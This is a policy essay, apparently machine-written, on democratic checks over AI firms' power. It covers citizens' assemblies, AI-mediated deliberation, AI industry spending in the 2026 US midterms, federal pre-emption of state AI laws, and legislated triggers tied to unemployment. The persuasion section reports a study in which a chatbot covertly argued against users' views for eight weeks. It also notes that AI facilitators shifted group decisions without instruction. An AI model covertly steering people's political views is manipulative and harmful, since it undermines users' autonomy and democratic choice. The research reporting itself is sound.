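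Ireland has the best record of turning the advice of citizens' assemblies into law. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair began meeting in October 2016 and spent five weekends on abortion, a question politicians had avoided for decades. Of the members who voted, 64% wanted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban, and a new law took effect in January 2019, a little over two years after the assembly first met.

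An assembly's support for a change doesn't guarantee the public's. In March 2024, 68% of Irish voters rejected an amendment on family and 74% rejected one on care. An earlier assembly had recommended changing those parts of the constitution, though the government had altered the wording. Governments can also ignore an assembly. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later rated the government's handling of their work 3.3 out of 10.

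Citizens' assemblies on AI have so far only given advice. In 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 randomly selected people to discuss the technology over three weekends. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University had run a deliberative poll with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Organisers of such polls survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it with one another and with experts, and then survey them again. Most participants thought chatbots should be allowed to use past conversations and to seem human as long as users knew about it. Meta chose the questions and had no obligation to follow the answers, so the poll was closer to market research than to democratic review.

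### AI-assisted deliberation

AI might make deliberation faster and open it to more people. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people who disagree find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion, for example on lowering the voting age.
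2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the winners to the group, who rank them.
5. Members criticise the leading statement, the system revises it, and they vote again.

Suppose two people prefer statement A, two prefer B, and one prefers a compromise, C. The first four all rank C second. C then beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the system chooses it even though only one person ranks it first.

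*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56% of participants in the original 2024 experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each question took about 15 minutes, and groups were less divided afterward. The first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their size, and the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight.

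Nothing was at stake in these discussions, however, and Tessler and colleagues don't know whether people would be as sincere in a real political fight. In the example above, A's two supporters could pretend to hate the compromise so that the model ranked it last for them. Under the Habermas Machine's voting method, C would then drop out and A and B would tie. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites a more basic objection from Volpe (2025), who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may work against people's freedom to reason and disagree for themselves.

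Later experiments had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide $7,200 among charities. An AI facilitator joined some of the five-minute discussions. It didn't significantly increase agreement, but it shifted the amounts for some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants trusted the process more with the facilitator, even though it influenced the result. They also preferred having it, mainly because they felt it included everyone, but the transcripts showed that participation was just as unequal as without it.

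AI seems to do better at preparing people to talk. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes watching an unrelated video, writing down their thoughts, or talking to a chatbot that asked about their reasoning without giving its own view. They then discussed public policy in groups. The chatbot groups had better discussions than the video groups by 0.31 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen chatbot group would have a better discussion than a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. Most of the benefit came in groups whose members disagreed. A language model scored the discussions, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

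Google DeepMind staff led all this work, so independent replication would be valuable. Scale is also a problem, because reading 100 words from each of 5,000 people takes more than 30 hours. An AI mediator can summarise them in minutes, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A larger assembly would therefore depend more on the summary and on whoever runs the model that writes it.

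### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies and their investors tried to influence who would write American AI law. Their super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

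The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $21.3 million on his primary, about 42% of their primary spending. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then mostly avoided close races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

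White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the cryptocurrency industry's committees as well. The side these committees supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. Many of the losers were Republicans in a good year for Democrats, so the money may have helped them, but not enough for them to win.

Voters resisted the industry where they could see what was at stake. On the same day, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Betz (2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) reports that voters in ten states backed restrictions, and mentions worries about electricity costs and local control.

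This is good evidence against the idea that AI firms can already buy elections, but weaker evidence about their influence between elections. Money can matter more in a committee vote on a technical amendment that voters haven't heard of. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups give to candidates who are certain to win, partly to reward loyalty. AI firms also have far more money than they spent. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone was about $180 million a day, so the two networks together spent less than the company took in every ten or eleven hours.

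### Governments that depend on AI firms

A government that relied on a few AI companies for its taxes would have less reason to follow a citizens' assembly. Oil states offer the closest comparison. Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy, partly because governments with oil money need fewer taxes from citizens. But Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew.

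Norway fits both findings, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Its experience suggests that countries should secure their powers of review before AI revenue replaces taxes on wages. But oil states still need some workers, soldiers and officials, and a highly automated state might need very few.

### AI persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If those abilities carried over to politics, whoever controlled the most persuasive systems could win the votes that are supposed to restrain them.

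Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a more reassuring result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

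The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of persuasion. AI seems very effective when people agree to discuss a question with it, and much less so when it slips arguments into other conversations. The number of people it reaches then matters as much as how persuasive it is. If a tenth of voters had one open conversation with the effect that Velez and colleagues measured, average opinion would move by about 2 points, compared with 1 point if everybody used the covert chatbot for eight weeks. A 2-point shift would have reversed the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. These figures assume that the effect lasts until polling day and that the other side has no chatbot, so they are probably too high for a real campaign.

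AI-assisted assemblies may be more exposed than elections, because the same system takes part in every discussion. The facilitators in the charity experiment shifted the money even though nobody told them to favour particular charities. An assembly could reduce this risk by using several models from different developers and publishing what each one wrote.

### Federal pre-emption of state AI laws

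A broad federal ban on state AI laws, a form of what lawyers call pre-emption, would close several intervention points at once, because states write the company laws that determine whether AI can run a business and have passed many of the American rules on automated decisions. It would also stop the fifty states from trying different approaches and copying the best.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has since tried other ways to limit these laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation would override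 a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has authority to override state law, a question no court has settled.

A state can give up an AI law before a court requires it to, as Colorado did with its 2024 act on high-risk AI. Colorado had already postponed the act when, in May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. Lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were still pending.

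Congress does have the power to pre-empt state laws, and its proposals have become narrower.

| Proposal | What states would lose |
|---|---|
| Draft bill, June 2026 | Laws related to AI development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| "Floor preemption", November 2026 | Only laws that protect people less than the federal one |

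The June draft came from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would pre-empt states for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. It would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI, and to enforce general laws and protections for children. Trahan then proposed the floor on 19 November, after Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, so its supporters will probably have to start again.

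Supporters of pre-emption want to avoid a patchwork of conflicting rules, an aim that Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) attributes to the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. They also have a democratic argument, since a strict California law can in effect regulate companies everywhere, though only Californians elected the people who wrote it. This argument is convincing if Congress passes real rules of its own, but if it doesn't, pre-emption leaves neither Congress nor the states regulating AI. Even a three-year ban on state rules starting in early 2027 would last until 2030, which could be most of the transition if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.

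A floor avoids most of this problem, but somebody must then decide which law is more protective. A state rule requiring very expensive audits might protect the public from accidents but also shield the largest developers from smaller rivals.

### Whether votes can check economic power

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that democratic review would work. He argues that great inequalities of wealth and influence are normal in democracies with free and fair elections. Citing the economic historian Karl Polanyi, he says that the US Constitution protected private property so strongly that voters had little power over owners, even after everyone could vote. On this view, more votes on AI would leave its owners in control.

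There is some evidence that policy in the United States follows the preferences of the rich more than those of average citizens. Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that average citizens' views had almost no effect on the outcome once they accounted for what rich people and interest groups wanted. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. That is a much smaller advantage than the first study suggests, although the figure doesn't include issues that wealthy people keep off the agenda.

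American voters have also changed the Constitution to reach property. The Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and the Sixteenth Amendment allowed one in 1913. The amendment is evidence against Veitch's claim that democracy can't touch economic power, but an 18-year delay would be far too long in a fast AI transition.

Veitch also claims that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law altogether, because it isn't a legal person and sanctions don't affect it. The court cases so far suggest otherwise. Judges in the SCHUFA and Uber cases could hold the company behind the algorithm responsible, so they didn't need to punish the algorithm itself. His warning would apply better to AI agents that hold their own money and have no identifiable owner.

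### Manipulation and delay

More direct democracy could make matters worse. In 2019 California passed a law that treated many app-based drivers as employees. Uber, Lyft and other companies then spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to exempt themselves. About 59% of voters approved it in 2020. The measure also required a seven-eighths majority for legislators to amend it, so one well-funded campaign largely removed the issue from later review. AI companies could use the same method. A state could guard against this by barring ballot measures from setting such high thresholds, or by having a citizens' assembly examine each measure before the vote.

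Review also delays benefits. If a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a year, a nine-month review would lead to 750 preventable deaths, even if it ends in approval. Tessler and colleagues mention that public consultations on allocating donated kidneys in the United States produced a fairer system, which doctors and patients praised, but took 20 years. Prior approval should therefore cover only choices that a later vote couldn't easily undo. For most others, a legislature can allow the use immediately and set a date for the permission to expire.

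### Verdict on the criteria

| Criterion | Prior approval by a legislature | Sunset clauses on permissions | Citizens' assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Moderate, because it can stop a project before anyone depends on it | Moderate to high, because owners have to keep winning votes | Low if governments can ignore them, moderate if a legislature must vote on their proposals |
| Time-sensitivity | High, because it can't cover what companies have already built | High, because owners will fight a new expiry date on a permission they hold | Moderate, because organisers need time to recruit members and earn trust |
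| Resistance to evasion | Moderate, because firms can split large projects | Low to moderate, because renewal can become routine | Moderate, because officials choose the question and the experts |
| Need for international agreement | Moderate, because projects can move abroad | Low | Low |
| Cost if the fear proves wrong | High if it covers many projects | Low to moderate, from uncertainty for investors | Low |
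| Risk of moving power to another holder | Moderate, because the majority party gains a veto | Moderate, because legislators can demand favours for renewal | Low |

Keeping state legislatures free to act is the most urgent of these tasks in the United States, since a broad federal ban on state action would limit what every other form of review could change. After that, expiry dates offer the most benefit for the effort involved. A law could let a company run a benefits system or an AI-managed business for two years. A standing assembly of about 100 citizens could examine the results in the last three months, and the legislature would then have to vote in public on whether to renew. That vote means little unless the agency has kept the staff and records it needs to take the work back. Where a renewal vote would come too late, legislators can write thresholds into the law in advance that trigger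 a response automatically.

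## Passing laws in advance that take effect when thresholds are crossed

Legislators can pass a policy in advance with a trigger, a threshold that brings the policy into force when a measured quantity crosses it. For example, Congress could vote in 2027 for an extra tax on AI profits that starts only if labour's share of US income falls below 50%.

A trigger also means that the tax's opponents, rather than its supporters, have to pass a bill when the labour share falls. An American bill must normally get past the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each side has an even chance at each stage, independent of the others. If supporters wait for the labour share to fall before proposing the tax, they have a one in eight chance of passing it. If the tax is already law, opponents have to win all three stages to repeal it, so it has a seven in eight chance of taking effect. Supporters still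 have to pass the original law, but they can do it while companies don't yet know how much they would owe.

### What a trigger needs

| Part | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The unemployment rate | It moves for reasons unrelated to AI, or misses the harm |
| Threshold | Above 5.5% for two quarters | It is too high to help in time, or so low that ordinary recessions cross it |
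| Measuring body | A national statistics office | Politicians put pressure on it |
| Automatic consequence | A tax rate rises | The agency responsible isn't ready |
| Way to switch it off | Below 5% for a year | The policy ends while people still need it |

The first threshold comes from a bill that Senator Brian Schatz was planning in February, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Crossing it would require federal grant and loan programmes, regulators and policymakers to prioritise effects on employment.

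Whether a trigger survives in court can depend on who measures the threshold. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which ordered automatic spending cuts whenever the federal deficit exceeded a target. The act gave the final say on the size of the cuts to the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that this breached the separation of powers. Presidents can also put pressure on statisticians. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report.

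### The delay calculation

Suppose a government needs 6 months to detect a problem, 24 to pass a law and 12 to put it into practice, which makes 42 months in all. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continues, quarterly sales will grow during the delay by a factor of

2^(42/9) ≈ 25

A trigger removes the 24 months of legislating. It saves more if the agency prepares in advance, and less if the indicator is slow.

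| Route | Detect | Legislate | Implement | Total | Growth in compute sold per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 6 months | 24 | 12 | 42 | 25-fold |
| Trigger, no preparation | 6 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 4-fold |
| Trigger, agency ready | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1.7-fold |
| Trigger, agency ready, slow indicator | 24 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 7-fold |

Chip sales are only a rough guide to economic power, and their growth may slow. If sales doubled every 18 months instead, they would grow 5-fold during the 42-month delay. The 24 months for legislation could also be too long or too short. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, but in March 2020 it passed a huge pandemic relief law within weeks.

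The pandemic suggests that triggers save less time for payments that millions of voters want immediately. Congress acted quickly, but many states still ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to deliver the emergency extensions. For payments, preparing the agency may matter more than writing the law early. Writing the law early matters more for a tax on powerful owners, because a crisis wouldn't make them any more willing to pay.

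### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) is the most detailed plan of this kind from an AI company. It uses the unemployment rate as its "primary trigger" because people understand the rate and governments measure it regularly.

| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts for more people; wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse one; tax credits for companies that keep and redeploy staff; training grants; easier occupational licensing; better job matching |
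| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; help for the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job; rules and incentives to slow job losses |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possible taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use; possible basic income, wealth funds and shared ownership; public money for work in fields such as care and teaching |

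Some measures change as unemployment rises. Unemployment insurance normally pays people in proportion to their old wages. Anthropic thinks this link to past wages becomes hard to justify once people have been out of work for years, and would move payments towards a common minimum. If the loss of work proved permanent, it would also phase out some of the earlier measures that tie income more closely to having a job. It wants any rules that slow job losses to cover every firm, since a firm that slowed its job cuts alone would lose business to the others.

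The framework is mostly a guide for policymakers, since only longer unemployment insurance would start automatically. Its highest threshold is ambiguous, because "historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% unemployment of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933. Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario, which contains most of the measures that would affect ownership. If unemployment reached that level, Congress would still have to start drafting those laws, and the full 42-month delay would apply.

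Unemployment of 10% is also a late warning. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US rate reached 10% only in October 2009, four months after the recession had officially ended. Causes other than AI can push unemployment above 10%, as the pandemic did for four months in 2020.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption exceeds "defined thresholds", but it doesn't specify the thresholds.

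### What unemployment misses

The unemployment rate counts jobless people only if they are looking for work. Suppose 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed. If AI then replaces 6 workers, who retire early or stop looking, employment falls from 95 to 89, but the unemployment rate rises only from 5% to 5.3%.

The US figures for November 2026 had a similar pattern. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0%, but employers cut 6,000 jobs and the labour force shrank by 178,000. Hourly pay had grown by 3% over a year, less than the 3.7% rise in prices. A trigger based on unemployment alone would have counted the month as an improvement. These figures aren't evidence that AI was replacing workers. One economist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) pointed to near-zero net immigration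 and warned against judging from one month. In July, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, according to Fortune (2026).

Unemployment can also stay normal while a larger share of income goes to owners. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* models the US economy in 2030. In its "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. Unemployment stays within its historical range, but labour's share of income falls from about 60% to 56.1%. In an economy of $36.3 trillion, that is about $1.4 trillion a year going to owners instead of workers. In the "extreme" scenario, labour's share falls to 45.2% and unemployment rises above the level of a typical recession. The model leaves out advanced robots and any policy response, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

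Anthropic recognises part of this problem and tells governments to watch four other signals: labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income. It gives no thresholds for them, and none of them would show who owns the capital.

### Other indicators

Besides unsupervised AI spending, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. These come closer to measuring control than anything governments publish today.

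| Indicator | Do US data exist? | How late they arrive | How people could distort them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Yes, monthly | About a week | Hard to distort, but falls when people stop looking |
| Labour's share of income | Yes, quarterly | About five weeks, with later revisions | Owners who run a company can take profits as salary |
| AI firms' share of tax revenue | Only in part, because no agreed list of AI firms exists | Two years or more for detailed statistics | Firms can move profits abroad |
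| Concentration of equity | Yes, but the estimates rely on a survey held every three years | About three months, often using an older survey | Owners can use trusts or undervalue private companies |
| AI's share of GDP | No | Probably a year or more | Firms can label AI as ordinary software |
| Unsupervised AI spending | No | Days, if banks had to report it | A person can approve payments without reading them |
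| AI-made corporate decisions | No | Depends on company reports | A manager can sign whatever the AI proposes |

AI firms' share of tax revenue would be a poor trigger for a tax, because the more tax these firms avoided, the smaller the problem would appear. It is more useful as a warning that the government is coming to depend on a few companies.

AI's share of GDP is hard to define. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract that used to take ten hours, and AI now does nine hours of that work for $5. AI's share is 90% if statisticians count the hours it replaced, but 0.5% if they count what the lawyer paid for it. The second measure could fall even as AI does more of the work, if AI also gets cheaper.

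Labour's share of income is the best available indicator of income moving to owners, and the concentration of equity is the best indicator of which owners receive it. Neither can show whether AI caused the change. That may not matter much for a policy meant to limit concentration, since concentrated ownership gives owners the same power whatever caused it.

Congress is considering ways to fill some of the gaps. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject in the year to March 2026. One, from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require major companies and federal agencies to report each quarter on jobs lost to AI, according to FedScoop. Employers would decide which job losses AI had caused, so a company could blame weak sales instead.

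### Combining indicators

Any one of several indicators could start the AI Dividend, a plan by the New York legislator Alex Bores for direct payments to Americans. Citizens Union lists sustained falls in labour force participation, falling pay in affected industries, and fast AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth.

Suppose a government has three independent indicators. Each has a 10% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong and a 30% chance of missing a real problem.

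| Rule | False alarm | Missed problem |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 3% | 22% |

Requiring only one indicator to cross its threshold suits measures that are easy to reverse, such as temporary payments, while a heavy tax is better suited to requiring two. In practice the indicators would partly move together, so combining them would help less than the table suggests.

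A gradual response also gives companies less reason to manipulate a trigger. If a large tax starts at exactly 6% unemployment, companies would gain a lot by keeping the figure at 5.9%. They would gain much less if the rate rose a little with each tenth of a point. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August, takes this gradual approach. While unemployment is 5% or less, large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in areas like housing construction and child care. Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that taxing the higher of the two amounts would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

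The Tax Foundation, a think tank, argues that it would be a mistake to design policy now on the assumption that massive disruption is imminent. A pure trigger largely avoids this objection because it has little effect if the disruption never comes. Casar's bill doesn't avoid it entirely, since its tax starts at 2% or 3% even with full employment. If all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been subject to the tax, the company would have owed about $500 million for the quarter.

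### Extended unemployment benefits

The United States has used a trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks of payments for people who have used up their regular benefits, but only in states where unemployment is high. The basic indicator is the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers who are claiming regular benefits. According to the Hawaii Department of Labor and Industrial Relations, the rate over 13 weeks must be at least 5% and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the two previous years. The extra benefits stop when either condition fails.

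The second condition ends them if high unemployment lasts. Suppose a state's rate has been 3% for years, then jumps to 6% and stays there.

| Year at 6% | Average of the two previous years | Current rate compared with that average | Extra benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 200% | On |
| Second | 4.5% | 133% | On |
| Third | 6% | 100% | Off |

The programme shuts down in the third year even though nothing has improved. This would be a serious flaw in a trigger for AI, because AI might permanently reduce the demand for labour. After the 2008 crisis, Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, but this only postponed the problem.

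The indicator also fails to count people who have moved from regular benefits to an extension. If 100,000 people claim regular benefits and 60,000 of them use these up and move to an extension, the count falls to 40,000 even though nobody has found a job. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States*, a report from the California Policy Lab, found that this flaw had ended extended benefits in 33 states and territories since the autumn of 2020, despite high or even rising long-term unemployment.

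Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions on top of the programme, but these can also end too early, as when it let one lapse at the end of 2013. If a trigger had kept the extra weeks going until a state's unemployment fell to 5.5%, another 33 states would have offered them in 2014 and 11 in 2016, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. A bill before Congress would start extended benefits when a state's total unemployment rate averages 5.5% over three months. That would remove both flaws, since total unemployment includes people on extensions and the test doesn't compare the rate with earlier years.

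A policy can also change the indicator that triggers it. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2024) used five decades of data on these triggers and found that extending unemployment benefits raised unemployment substantially when existing benefits were short, but hardly at all when they were already long, as in the Great Recession. An extension that starts too early could therefore raise unemployment and stay in effect as a result.

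### Debt brakes and other budget rules

Budget rules are a harder test, because they force governments to do things that powerful groups dislike. Congress relaxed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit targets in 1987, when the cuts would have become painful, and replaced them in 1990. In 1997 it adopted a formula that automatically cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, if spending grew too fast. It cut fees in 2002, but Congress overrode it 17 times between 2003 and 2014 and repealed it in 2015.

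Germany put a "debt brake" into its constitution in 2009, limiting the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament can suspend it in an emergency and did so for every year from 2020 to 2023. In March 2025 it amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending and allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority, which made the rule harder to change than an ordinary law, but parliament still loosened it.

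Switzerland's debt brake has lasted better. In 2001, 85% of voters approved it, and federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to about 97 billion in 2019. The rule requires the government to make up for overspending in later years but lets it borrow more in recessions, so politicians have less reason to suspend it.

US Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and that rule has also survived. Congress delayed one increase by six months in 1983 but kept the rule. Tens of millions of pensioners would notice if it disappeared. Doctors, by contrast, were well organised and resisted a rule that few other people had heard of.

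A trigger that taxes AI owners looks more like the rule on doctors' fees. Paying the revenue to citizens would give the tax more defenders, but only once the payments had begun. Legislators could start with a very small yearly payment and let the trigger increase it, so that citizens would already have a payment to lose if owners demanded repeal.

### What has to come before any signal

Triggers suit policies that a government can start quickly and that still work after concentration has begun. These include longer unemployment benefits, higher consumption taxes combined with equal payments to everyone, public jobs, higher tax rates on economic rents, and a requirement that decision systems get new approval once they become widely used.

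Other policies lose too much of their effect if they start only after an indicator moves. Anthropic puts capital accounts in its mildest scenario because they "must start before disruption is visible". Merger review, levies paid in shares and rules that keep experienced staff in government agencies also have to come early. So do ownership registers and new statistics, because some triggers can't work without them.

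Some policies can be carried out in two stages. Congress could create a public wealth fund now, including its voting rules and a list of companies, and have it receive more money when a trigger is met. It could also obtain warrants now and decide later whether to exercise them.

### Verdict on the criteria

| Criterion | Triggers for income support | Triggers for taxes and ownership |
|---|---|---|
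| Leverage | Low for ownership, high for living standards | Moderate to high, if the trigger survives |
| Time-sensitivity | Moderate, because legislatures can pass payments quickly in a crisis | High, because owners will resist more once they know what they would owe |
| Resistance to evasion | Moderate to high | Low to moderate, because owners can distort some indicators and lobby for suspension |
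| Need for international agreement | Low | The same as for the policy it starts |
| Cost if the fear proves wrong | Low, unless an ordinary recession sets it off | Low, though the prospect of a tax may deter some investment |
| Risk of moving power to another holder | Low to moderate, because people come to depend on state payments | Moderate, because whoever controls the statistics can start or stop the policy |

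In terms of the earlier rule for acting now or waiting, a trigger makes a policy more likely to remain possible once the evidence is clear, and avoids most of its cost if the danger never appears. But legislators have to agree in advance on what the policy should be, and they may not manage that for a wealth fund or a tax on capital. They could still agree to require a public vote in both chambers on a prepared bill within 60 days of a threshold being crossed. Owners could still get the bill defeated, but they couldn't keep it from reaching a vote.
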